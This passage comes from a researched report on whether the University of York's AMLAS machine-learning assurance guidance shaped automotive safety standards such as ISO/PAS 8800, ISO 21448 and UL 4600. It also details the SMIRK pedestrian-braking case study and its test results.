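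The Bosch letter, which is particularly important for ISO 21448 and also covers ISO/TR 4804, may have been written by someone who already had ties to York. Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, states that Simon Burton was Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at Bosch before joining the institute in September 2020. Burton has a York doctorate and had been a visiting professor there since 2019. The case study covers the period up to December 2020 and gives neither a name nor a date for the letter, so the writer could be Burton or a successor.

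Because of the end date, the letters are also not evidence that the published AMLAS guidance had influence, though they could reflect York's earlier papers on machine learning. Two of the documents were unfinished. ISO 21448 existed only as the 2019 PAS, and York lists ISO/IEC TR 5469 as "AWI", the code for a project that a committee has approved but not completed.

### The 2022 impact review

York's autonomy programme published an impact review in December 2022. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which co-funded the programme, says independent evaluators did the research for the review. They produced 13 in-depth case studies, interviewed team members, surveyed the programme's community and attended workshops. Although the evaluators came from outside, their interviews and survey drew on people connected to the programme, so the survey was unlikely to include standards committee members who had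 never heard of AMLAS. The foundation also says that new standards reference the programme's guidance, which readers can check in the standards' bibliographies.

Lydia Gauerhof is the Bosch engineer whose paper supplied the figures for the crossing example in AMLAS. In the University of York's *Industry and academia working together to make autonomous systems safer for all*, she recalls that there was no ISO standard for AI and that she and Burton saw a need for agreement between universities and industry. They wrote a paper with Hawkins and Habli on how to argue for confidence in the evidence of a model's performance. Gauerhof then became a programme fellow, led the work on pedestrian crossings and joined the experts who reviewed the draft of AMLAS. After AMLAS was published, York's programme ran two workshops on it for Bosch, which shared the guidance across its departments.

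Gauerhof says that AMLAS is clear to people whose background is in AI rather than safety, and that engineers can check their own arguments against it. Her comments are good evidence that a large supplier took an interest in AMLAS, but she does not credit it with any part of a standard.

Her account also shows that ideas moved from industry to York. Bosch engineers wrote papers with the York group, supplied a worked example and reviewed the draft. An idea that appears in both AMLAS and a later car standard could therefore have started at Bosch.

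The evaluation includes testimony from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. A scientist there credited AMLAS with some influence although it was not cited. The claim is modest enough to be plausible, and a search of bibliographies would miss such influence. In an earlier letter, for the 2021 case study, a senior fellow at Dstl doubted that any safety case in the world had escaped the influence of York's work, a claim too broad to test. Dstl is also a long-standing collaborator, since one of its researchers co-wrote the 2019 survey behind the AMLAS data criteria. Its testimony concerns defence more than cars, so it is little evidence of what happened on ISO's automotive committees.

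### Two York seats at BSI

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Publications* page lists York's Mark Nicholson as a member of the steering group for PAS 1882 and confirms that BSI published the specification in March 2021. Drafting, consulting and revising take time, so the group probably did most of its work before York released AMLAS in February 2021. The specification's subject, data for investigating incidents, is also some way from machine-learning assurance. Nicholson's membership shows that York took part in British standards work, but it is poor evidence that AMLAS influenced the specification.

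A steering group also has many other members. BSI (2022) counted over 75 organisations on the steering groups in its programme for connected and automated vehicles, and more than 1,000 comments. One member can still matter a lot if the group asks them to write a passage, as happened with Kelly, but York does not claim this for Nicholson.

Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, is a more promising link to ISO/PAS 8800. The author's note in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists him as a member of BSI committee AUE/32/1, the British mirror committee for ISO/TC 22/SC 32.

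The note appeared in January 2025, a month after ISO/PAS 8800, and doesn't give the date Hawkins joined. That date matters because the chance to change the text came before publication. *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards* (Ramesh, 2024) lists comments on a working draft in April and May, comments on a committee draft in August and September, and a vote planned for early 2024. The comment rounds therefore appear to have taken place in 2023. Hawkins could have proposed changes through BSI if he was a full member by then, but if he joined after the vote, his membership can't explain anything in the document.

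What Hawkins could contribute also depended on his committee role, because observers and members who only receive papers are not allowed to comment (BSI, 2023). His membership does not show that he worked on AI, since the mirror committee covers all the subcommittee's work, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

Hawkins certainly had a role after ISO/PAS 8800 was published, when BSI issued his guide to applying it to a traffic-sign detector. Companies that use this guide learn to apply ISO/PAS 8800 from the lead author of AMLAS, whatever he contributed to the text of ISO/PAS 8800 itself. In June 2026, ISO's working group began its own technical report on applying the document, which DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists as a project.

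### Simon Burton and ISO/PAS 8800

Burton had the most important committee role of anyone with a York connection. He was convenor, or leader, of the ISO working group that wrote ISO/PAS 8800, and project lead for the document. His connection with York changed over time, so how far his role is evidence of York's influence depends on the order of events.

Simon Burton studied computer science at York, finished his doctorate there in 2001 and spent most of the next two decades in the car industry. York made him a visiting professor in 2019, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023). He also became one of the 20 fellows of York's autonomy programme, at the suggestion of its director, John McDermid. In September 2020 he left Bosch for Fraunhofer IKS.

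ISO began the ISO/PAS 8800 project on 10 September 2021, seven months after AMLAS came out. Later that month, a representative presented the working group's plans to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles (ISO, 2021). Burton was leading the ISO group by 2023, while still at Fraunhofer. By July 2024, he also held York's Chair of Systems Safety and was business lead for the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (University of York, *Spotlight profile*, 2024). ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024.

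York therefore gave Burton his chair when he was already leading the committee, and probably after the text had gone through its main rounds of comments. Citing the chair as evidence that a York professor had led the work from the beginning would be misleading. But Burton had already been a visiting professor at York for about two years when the ISO project began, and he had written with Hawkins and Habli. He very likely knew AMLAS well, and the committee very likely had access to York's ideas through him, but his career does not show which ones it used.

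A convenor can decide what a group discusses and encourage compromise, but does not settle the text alone. Burton also brought his own ideas. He was first author of the confidence paper, written with Gauerhof, Hawkins and Habli. The University of York's *New approach to managing the safety of automated driving systems* reports that he and McDermid wrote about uncertainty in safety assurance while he was at Fraunhofer. If one of these ideas appears in both AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800, Burton may have contributed it to both.

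In the University of York's *Shaping the problems that need solving to enable the safe introduction*, Burton says that without the programme, researchers would have worked separately and his own work would have seemed "a lone voice". The programme let people test ideas across industries and gave them enough support to act on the results. He also criticises industries for becoming resistant to change, particularly in the language of their standards, and thinks the programme can disrupt this.

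Burton, who later led a standard, gives an informed view of what would have happened without York, but York published that view about its own programme. He credits the programme with building agreement and does not say that ISO/PAS 8800 took anything from AMLAS. He says he would have pursued his ideas anyway, but fewer people would have accepted them. York could then have affected the standard by helping to make a way of thinking respectable, which a comparison of texts would not detect.

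### A committee member from General Motors

Ramesh, who works in research at General Motors, took part in the ISO/PAS 8800 project and has no evident tie to York. He says the document builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, is compatible with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and harmonises ideas from an ISO 21448 annex on machine learning. He mentions neither York nor AMLAS. Simkin, another industry specialist, gives a similar list of relevant documents in his 2023 survey and does not mention them either.

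Their silence is only weak evidence against borrowing, because both were giving short overviews of standards, which usually list other standards and leave out the research behind them. It would be stronger evidence if Ramesh had listed the academic work the group consulted and left out AMLAS. Still, by his account, the committee could have developed ISO/PAS 8800 without AMLAS, by extending ISO's existing documents to cover AI.

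York may also have influenced ISO/PAS 8800 indirectly. York cites the Fraunhofer IESE letter as evidence that its research influenced ISO/IEC TR 5469, and Ramesh names that report as a foundation of ISO/PAS 8800. Ideas from York could have reached ISO/PAS 8800 through the report even if nobody in the working group had read AMLAS. But the report was at an early stage when York submitted its case study, and Ramesh does not specify what ISO/PAS 8800 took from the report, so neither source traces a particular idea from York to ISO/PAS 8800.

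## UL 4600: what its dates and sources show

The influences on UL 4600 are easier to trace than those on ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600's lead drafter, Philip Koopman, has written at length about his sources and reasons, and its first edition came out ten months before AMLAS. AMLAS could therefore have influenced only the 2022 and 2023 editions, while York's older safety-case work could have influenced all three.

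The project started in the United States after a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A month later, according to Mobility Engineering, Mike Wagner of the safety company Edge Case Research gave a talk at an Underwriters Laboratories (UL) event, and UL's Deborah Prince began discussing a standard with him. Koopman was Edge Case Research's chief technology officer and also taught at Carnegie Mellon University. The company had a commercial interest in a standard that calls for evidence. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting for the company to a mining-safety partnership, said that developers needed products to collect that evidence.

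### Prompt elements and the snow example

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition's scope (UL, 2023) includes the case of a car mistakenly trying to hand over control when it never should. It does not cover whether a given warning, such as three seconds, is long enough for a person to take over, or any credit for a human driver's contribution to safety. AMLAS, by contrast, lets a team relax a requirement on a component if a human is supervising.

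Each clause of UL 4600 is a requirement followed by a list of prompt elements. A safety case must address each prompt or justify setting it aside. The prompts are graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black pieces of tyre tread on a freshly paved black road. UL does not regard the lists as complete and expects design teams to add to them.

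A manufacturer can often deal with a prompt element by excluding it from the operational design domain (ODD), but then has to argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. UL's example is snow. Even if the ODD excludes snow, a forecast can be wrong and snow may start during a trip. The manufacturer therefore argues that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. Stopping there is also risky, so the manufacturer needs evidence that snow is rare enough in that area for occasional stops to be acceptable. An argument that works in Phoenix would probably fail in Buffalo. SACE, which York published two years after the first edition of UL 4600, has a separate stage for operation outside the planned conditions.

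### Assessors, indicators and updates

The manufacturer needs an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the same company. Koopman (2021) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that under the first edition, this person mainly checked whether the safety case was complete and traceable, while experts within the development team judged its technical content. The second edition requires the assessor to examine the technical substance as well as the form, according to Koopman (2022) in *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2*. The manufacturer does not have to publish the safety case or even announce that it conforms to the standard.

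The work continues after the vehicle goes into service. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why by comparison with ISO 21448, which is based on the assumption that a manufacturer can remove all unreasonable risk before release. That may be impossible if roads hold a very large number of very rare hazards. If there are 10,000 such hazards and a car meets each one on average once in 100 million miles, it will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing would reveal only about 100 of the hazards, and fixing all of those would reduce the rate of encounters by about 1%.

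UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that help show whether the safety case still holds once vehicles are in use. For instance, a manufacturer might track how often its cars detect a pedestrian too late to brake gently. The manufacturer also needs a process for turning such findings into engineering changes. AMLAS gives less guidance on this stage than on any other, so UL 4600 is stronger here.

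UL planned to revise UL 4600 every year or two. It published editions in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's catalogue still listed the third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

### Machine learning and perception

The panel voted on a draft dated 13 December 2019. According to the public record of that draft, UL (2019), the vast majority of its content is identical to the first edition. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, examined the draft's clauses on sensing, perception and machine learning. They found that it specified claims a manufacturer has to support but left the test methods open.

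One of these claims is that the vehicle's perception performs acceptably. The manufacturer must support it with at least the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. The false-negative rate is the share of real objects that the system misses, FN / (FN + TP), where FN is the number missed and TP is the number detected. A false positive is a "ghost" object that the system reports when nothing is there.

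A detector with a low overall false-negative rate can still have a dangerous weakness. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing, which might leave a car unable to recognise a construction worker directing traffic. Suppose a test includes 1,000 pedestrians, 10 of them in yellow, and the detector misses 8 of those 10 and 2 of the other 990. Its overall false-negative rate is 1%, but it misses 80% of the people in yellow.

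UL 4600 requires the safety case to address the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased data, including machine-learning training data, test data and field reports. These terms overlap with accuracy, completeness and balance, three of the four data criteria in York's AMLAS. The overlap is poor evidence of borrowing, because any engineer listing possible data problems would probably include the same ones.

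AMLAS provides much more of the method than UL 4600 does, from data requirements to hidden verification data. Under UL 4600, a manufacturer could follow the AMLAS steps or choose others, as long as it can defend the claims. Neither document sets a maximum false-negative rate.

### Who wrote the shared definition?

UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from the British standard Def Stan 00-56, as AMLAS does. Koopman and Widen confirm this and say that UL 4600's drafters reconciled their definitions with safety standards from other industries. York could still have influenced UL 4600 indirectly if York researchers wrote the Def Stan 00-56 definition.

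According to the University of York, John McDermid was the lead author of the 2017 revision of Def Stan 00-56. The definition is at least ten years older, since it appears in clause 9.1 of Issue 4 of the standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007).

The definition probably goes back to Issue 3, dated 17 December 2004. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes Issue 3 as a move from mandatory processes towards safety cases with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. The ministry's revision note for Issue 4 mentions only clearer content and the removal of the "interim" label, so the definition is unlikely to have been new in that issue.

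Part of the wording is older still and came from the consultancy Adelard. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) compares the definition in Adelard's 1998 manual with the one in the revised defence standard.

| Part of the definition | Adelard, 1998 | Def Stan 00-56, Issue 4, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What a safety case consists of | "a documented body of evidence" | "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" |
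| What it must provide | "a convincing and valid argument" | "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" |
| What it must show | The system is "adequately safe" | The system is "safe" |
| Limits | "for a given application in a given environment" | The same words |

The main change in the later definition is that the argument now comes first. This is consistent with York's influence, because York's notation was designed to show arguments clearly, but Adelard had its own notation for the same purpose. Bloomfield and Bishop also say that Adelard drafted the safety-case requirements in the defence standards. They were writing about their own company, and the passage is mainly about the standards of the 1990s, so it doesn't establish who wrote the later definition.

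McDermid was close to the revision that produced Issue 3. In November 2001 he co-wrote workshop notes that were available from the secretary of the committee responsible for the standard. *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* (McDermid, 2003) then outlined proposals for reworking Def Stan 00-56, and *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 3* (McDermid, 2005) presented the finished version to engineers. He may well have helped to write the definition. But the 2007 standard credits only a committee, and neither of York's impact accounts, which were written to record York's achievements, credits York with the definition.

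York researchers later worked with the standard. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, introduced guidance on how software could comply with Issue 4. Richard Hawkins therefore already knew the standard when he used its definition in AMLAS.

York's influence on British defence standards is clearer in later issues. York says the 2017 revision is based on its 4+1 principles, one of which concerns preserving the intent of a design. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) keeps the shared definition and adds a note on machine learning. A contractor who cannot trace a requirement through to its implementation must still maintain the requirement's intent. This is very close to York's principle, but it appeared after the third edition of UL 4600.

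### Looking for York behind the standard

Koopman and three colleagues explained the approach behind UL 4600 in a 2019 conference paper. Most of its 16 references are to standards and government documents, including the 2017 issue of Def Stan 00-56, and none are to York research. The paper also cites the German PEGASUS project. York says the project adopted York's approach to safety arguments, so some of York's general work may have reached the drafters that way.

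York may also have influenced UL 4600 through medical devices. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that standards based on safety cases already existed for such devices, citing infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body. The University of York records in its account of GSN that American guidance on infusion pumps from 2010 cites Tim Kelly's thesis. If Koopman meant that guidance, one of his precedents had drawn on York's work.

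A third route is through Uber, whose head of self-driving safety, Nat Beuse, was among the first members of the UL 4600 panel. He said that Uber had a lot to contribute from its own work. The company published its safety case framework in July 2019, five months before the voting draft, and used York's notation, GSN, according to York's 2021 case study. However, UL 4600 does not prescribe what a safety case should look like, so a manufacturer can conform without GSN. All three routes involve York's general safety-case work, not its machine-learning guidance.

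The panel that approved the first edition had 31 members. Mobility Engineering names eight of the organisations they came from, none of them York, but it also mentions several academic institutions without naming them. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists the United Kingdom among the countries represented. York could have had a member, but this is unlikely, because it would have had good reason to say so in the 2021 case study. The case study covers the first eight months after UL 4600 came out and counts 17 standards and guidelines that York's work influenced, including in mining, but does not mention UL 4600.

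AMLAS was available before the second edition, which entered panel review by August 2021. Koopman's summary of that edition lists seven task groups, on safety cases, faults and hazards, assessment, sensor requirements, object tracking, safe egress and terminology. None dealt specifically with training data or model learning, where AMLAS would be most useful. The safety-case group improved the standard's terminology and structure. If York's older work influenced the edition, it most likely did so through these changes, but Koopman credits no outside source for them.

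The third edition mainly added autonomous trucks. UL Standards & Engagement also lists new requirements covering the aftermath of a crash, including hazards from vehicle parts that switch on unexpectedly. None of these changes has an evident connection to AMLAS, though the announcements might have left out a small amendment to the machine-learning clauses. The only documented reference from one text to the other is in AMLAS, which recommends UL 4600 to its readers.

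Koopman has since drawn on work with a York connection. He and Widen credit several documents, including a 2022 set of safety objectives for autonomous systems, with contributing to their earlier research on risk. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club wrote the objectives, and York says that its own Rob Alexander led the development of an earlier version. Koopman and Widen acknowledged the documents in 2024, a year after the third edition of UL 4600, so the acknowledgement is not evidence that York influenced the standard.

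### Checklists and argument patterns

Under both UL 4600 and the York methods, a developer should write out the safety argument so that someone else can challenge it. An AMLAS pattern provides the main claims and the links between them, while a UL 4600 list provides things that could go wrong.

In 2010, Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that a safety case can show compliance with standards, support claims about the system's behaviour, or demonstrate that known vulnerabilities do not cause a problem. They call the goal-based approach top-down and the vulnerability-based approach bottom-up, and note that a safety case can combine them. York's patterns are goal-based, while UL 4600 combines explicit claims with a very long list of vulnerabilities. Its drafters did not need York's machine-learning work to arrive at that combination.

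The drafters had practical reasons for preferring lists. Nobody had deployed self-driving cars to a mass market, and the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it. Prince stressed that UL 4600 does not, for example, tell a company to use lidar. Koopman wanted a standard that would stop companies from missing something important without locking them into methods that might soon be outdated. AMLAS patterns do not specify sensors either, but they assume AMLAS's sequence of stages, so a company with a very different design would have to rework the patterns.

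Lists of prompts also help counter confirmation bias. A team that wants to believe its car is safe may never think of tyre treads lying on black tarmac, and a blank argument pattern does not mention such hazards. But a team can work through every prompt and still produce a weak argument, because a list does not show whether the evidence supports the claim. A company could use both lists and patterns, since UL 4600 allows different kinds of argument within one safety case. For example, an AMLAS argument about a pedestrian detector could fit inside a UL 4600 case for the whole vehicle.

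### What counts as safe

UL 4600 excludes ethical questions, legal liability and the level of risk that society should accept. These exclusions follow from Koopman's aim of standardising the safety case and leaving the product to the manufacturer. The safety case must define what "safe" means for the vehicle, so a company that added UL 4600 to AMLAS and SACE would still have to decide for itself what casualty rate is acceptable.

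Koopman has become dissatisfied with how vehicle standards define safety, and he and Widen find the definitions in ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 too narrow. The two ISO standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 counts only physical injury or damage to people as harm. UL 4600 also counts damage to property, animals and the environment, and it considers the vehicle's total risk as well as its individual hazards.

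The examples come mainly from robotaxis. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. A car that stops because it cannot handle a situation may be working as its designers intended and may hit nobody, but it can still block a fire engine. None of the reported cases definitively led to an injury, so a definition based on crashes would miss most of them.

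Koopman and Widen also argue that a fall in total risk is not enough. They imagine automated driving that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, then 50 would die afterwards, 40 of them pedestrians. Many people would reject that outcome even though fewer people die.

Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. Reducing risk would usually be one of them, and others could forbid breaking traffic law or shifting danger onto vulnerable groups. The proposal makes ethical choices part of the safety case, but someone still has to choose the constraints and decide what happens when they conflict. Koopman and Widen present it as the start of a discussion.

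Koopman and Widen also propose dropping the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case that UL 4600 and AMLAS share, because a car without a driver has to remain safe when it leaves the conditions its designers planned for. The snow example shows that UL 4600 already requires manufacturers to think about this. Koopman and Widen want it in the definition itself because companies have an incentive to interpret definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. The third edition of UL 4600 keeps the British wording.

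## ISO 21448 and a pedestrian braking system assured with both methods

UL 4600 specifies what a safety case must address, while ISO 21448 sets out a process for finding situations in which a vehicle works as built but still does something dangerous. In *Safety as Standard*, Holland gives the example of a car with automatic braking on a motorway slip road. The radar detects a metal sign marking a sharp bend, and the car brakes hard even though the driver intends to follow the bend. ISO 26262 does not cover this event because nothing in the car has broken.

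### From the specification to vehicles in use

Engineers first describe the function, the sensors and software behind it, and the known limitations. They then identify hazards, considering only the consequences of bad behaviour, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking, and leaving the causes for later. Behaviour that cannot lead to harm needs no further work.

For the remaining hazards, the engineers set acceptance criteria, which define how much risk is tolerable, for example as a maximum number of incidents per operating hour. From these they derive validation targets, which are test results that would show that the vehicle meets the criteria. Holland notes that the process does not use the integrity levels by which ISO 26262 grades risk.

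The engineers then look for causes. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. On the slip road, the functional insufficiency is that the braking system cannot tell a sign from an obstacle, and the triggering condition is a metal sign directly ahead of the car. To find such conditions, engineers can combine factors listed in ISO's 2019 specification, such as hail, tollgates, manhole covers and animals jumping into the road.

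If the risk is too high, the engineers change the function. They can improve a sensor or algorithm, restrict where the function operates, or hand control to the driver. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis. Once the design is acceptable, they verify it in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. Under the 2022 edition, they also monitor vehicles in use and evaluate any new problems.

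### Four areas of scenarios

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. An example from the 2019 specification shows how a scenario can move between areas. A detector recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, but the software rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. The remedy is a second braking system with its own sensing and processing. A child on a slow scooter can illustrate the remaining area, which covers scenarios that are unknown but not hazardous.

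| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: a test shows that the car ignores the skateboarder | Area 1: with the second system, the car brakes for the skateboarder |
| Unknown | Area 3: nobody has thought of skateboarders, and the car would ignore one | Area 4: nobody has thought of the scooter, but the car would brake for it |

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. Area 2 is easier because they can test each scenario in it. For area 3, they need indirect evidence, such as long test drives. If hazardous events happen at random at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one event per million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million event-free hours of driving. The 2019 specification therefore also allows design measures, systematic analyses and dedicated experiments as evidence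 that area 3 is small enough.

### Machine learning in the annexes

The guidance on machine learning in the 2022 edition is in an informative annex, D.2, "Implications for machine learning". It appears to have been developed from Annex G of the 2019 specification, which covers training that ends before the vehicle goes into use. Annex G is two pages long, and D.2 was about six pages long in ISO's draft of January 2021.

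Annex G describes an example training process. Engineers collect data on test tracks, in simulation and on ordinary roads, label the objects in it and check the labels. They train the model and test it on the training data against criteria such as acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. A model can pass this test by learning coincidental correlations, so the annex suggests another test on separately collected and labelled data. It also recommends a structured search for sources of bias, such as the choice of routes, drivers and driving conditions.

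For the point about coincidental correlations, Annex G cites a 2017 paper by Philip Koopman and Mike Wagner, who both later worked on UL 4600. The 2022 bibliography lists the same paper among several works on machine learning, which probably belong to Annex D.2. Two of these works cover how a model can estimate its own uncertainty, and three cover how people can interpret what it has learnt. One of those three is about "Clever Hans" predictors, which are models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. They are named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. The annex therefore seems to have kept the concern about coincidental correlations and added newer research on it.

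AMLAS gives developers more help with requirements than Annex G does. ISO 21448 sets its acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle, and Annex G calls for pass/fail criteria for the model without explaining how to derive them. Stage 2 of AMLAS is devoted to translating vehicle-level requirements into requirements for the model.

The two documents overlap more on data. Annex G's coverage and diversity resemble AMLAS's completeness and balance, and its label checks serve the same purpose as AMLAS's accuracy criterion. Under AMLAS, the team also writes and justifies its data requirements before collecting any data.

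Both documents call for separate verification data, but only AMLAS specifies that these data be hidden from the developers. ISO 21448 calls for a more extensive search for unknown hazards to the whole vehicle than AMLAS does. AMLAS came too late to be the source of anything in Annex G.

### What changed between 2019 and 2022

The full standard is 181 pages long, compared with 54 for the main text and annexes of the 2019 specification. ISO revised the definitions to clarify how a hazard arises, for example by replacing "triggering event" with "triggering condition". It also describes the 2022 standard as providing a "general argument framework", a phrase absent from the 2019 scope. But the 2019 specification already relied on argument. Only its objectives were normative, and a manufacturer could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had achieved them.

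One change between the 2019 and 2022 editions has a clear tie to York. ISO adopted York's notation, GSN, for structuring the safety argument, as guidance, not as a requirement. The January 2021 draft contains about 19 pages of GSN examples, and the 2022 bibliography cites a paper on the notation by Tim Kelly and Rob Weaver, while the 2019 bibliography contains nothing from York. The adoption of GSN may be part of what the Bosch letter meant by York's influence on ISO 21448, but the notation comes from York's work in the 1990s.

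No similar evidence connects Annex D.2 to AMLAS. The draft that went to the vote before York announced AMLAS already contained the annex. ISO's public preview of the 2022 edition includes 50 of the 57 works in the bibliography. AMLAS is not among them, and the other seven are all outside the group of works on machine learning.

After the draft vote, when AMLAS was available, the committee added a line to the table of what each standard covers. The line places the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within ISO 21448. Nothing in it is distinctive to York's work, and the draft's introduction already mentioned machine learning.

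York's earlier papers could still have reached the committee, but other people were working on the same problem. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (October 2019), Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues tried to fit machine-learning development to both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448. Most of them worked for exida, a safety company, and none were at York.

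### The SMIRK study

A Swedish team from the research institute RISE, Lund University and four engineering companies tested in practice whether AMLAS and ISO 21448 work together. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built an emergency-braking system called SMIRK and wrote a complete AMLAS safety case for its pedestrian detector. They believe theirs was the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its authors, although they invited those authors to give a workshop.

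SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the team says nobody should use it in a real vehicle. Its ODD is deliberately easy: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK passes a camera image to the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and rules reject physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

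The team used the draft of ISO 21448 for the braking system, SMIRK, and AMLAS for its machine-learning component. They identified two dangers in a hazard workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for a "ghost", which could be fatal too, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it. The resulting system requirements were the starting point for AMLAS. The workshop also supported the assumption in stage 1 of AMLAS that the component is given the right requirements.

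The team then produced all 34 AMLAS artefacts. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the plans for the data. As a result, the team added requirements to recognise pedestrians of any size or appearance.

Many of the numbers came from the York and Bosch work on pedestrian crossings. The team took the required accuracy of 93%, for instance, from the AMLAS example and checked in experiments that it was feasible for SMIRK. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents, as an ISO 21448 acceptance criterion would suggest. The study therefore shows how the documents connect, but not how to derive a detector's threshold from the acceptable risk for a vehicle.

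### Simulated pedestrians and the monitor

The team ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. Another 100 scenarios contained a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder to represent objects that should not trigger braking. The images and labels took up about 185 gigabytes.

Borg and colleagues split the data so that each pedestrian figure appeared in only one of the three data sets. The developers trained the detector on three adults, and the verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from Infotiv, who had taken no part in developing the model, ran the verification. This arrangement follows AMLAS closely and tests whether the detector can recognise people unlike those it was trained on.

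The detector was YOLOv5s, a small, openly available neural network with about 7.5 million parameters. To decide whether it had found a pedestrian, the team compared its bounding box *A* with the correct box *B* using intersection over union, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as correct. This is looser than the 10% tolerance in the AMLAS example, where a 44-by-110 box around a 40-by-100 pedestrian is barely acceptable and scores 4,000 / 4,840, or about 0.83. SMIRK applies the 10% rule only to the labels in its data.

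The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects an image when the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004. The team switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people there.

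On the verification data, the detector and monitor together stayed within all four of the limits that the testers applied to detection rates.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
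| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

For the last limit, the testers allowed 3% of runs to have more than one miss, but the written requirement allows only 1%. The detector alone would have met the written requirement, but with the monitor it does not.

Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All of the extra misses were within 50 metres, where a driver has the least time to react.

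The monitor's rejections caused 2,762 extra misses, and the published counts show that 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Each pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 metres. On that estimate, SMIRK missed him in nearly 9% of them, above the 7% limit that it met overall. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed the worker far more often than the child, although Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group, mainly because a distant child fills only a few pixels.

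In ISO 21448's terms, the worker's appearance is a triggering condition for an insufficiency in the monitor. Now that the scenario is known, the engineers would have to show that the risk is acceptable or modify the function. The scenario also casts doubt on the requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

### Braking tests and practical difficulties

The team then tested the whole system. Six properties of a scenario, such as the pedestrian's appearance and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations, from which the team chose 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. That test still counted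 as a pass because SMIRK only had to start braking. SMIRK did not brake for any of the geometric shapes.

Borg and colleagues found it difficult to teach the detector what was not a pedestrian. The simulator contains only what people add to it, so the training images showed few other objects. The detector learnt to distinguish people from basic shapes only after the team added images of cylinders. Real roads would provide far more variety, but also far more situations to analyse.

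The test results were also hard to interpret. If a detector finds a real pedestrian but draws the box badly, the detection can count as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. The team spent considerable time agreeing on what the measures meant, and recommends training for other projects.

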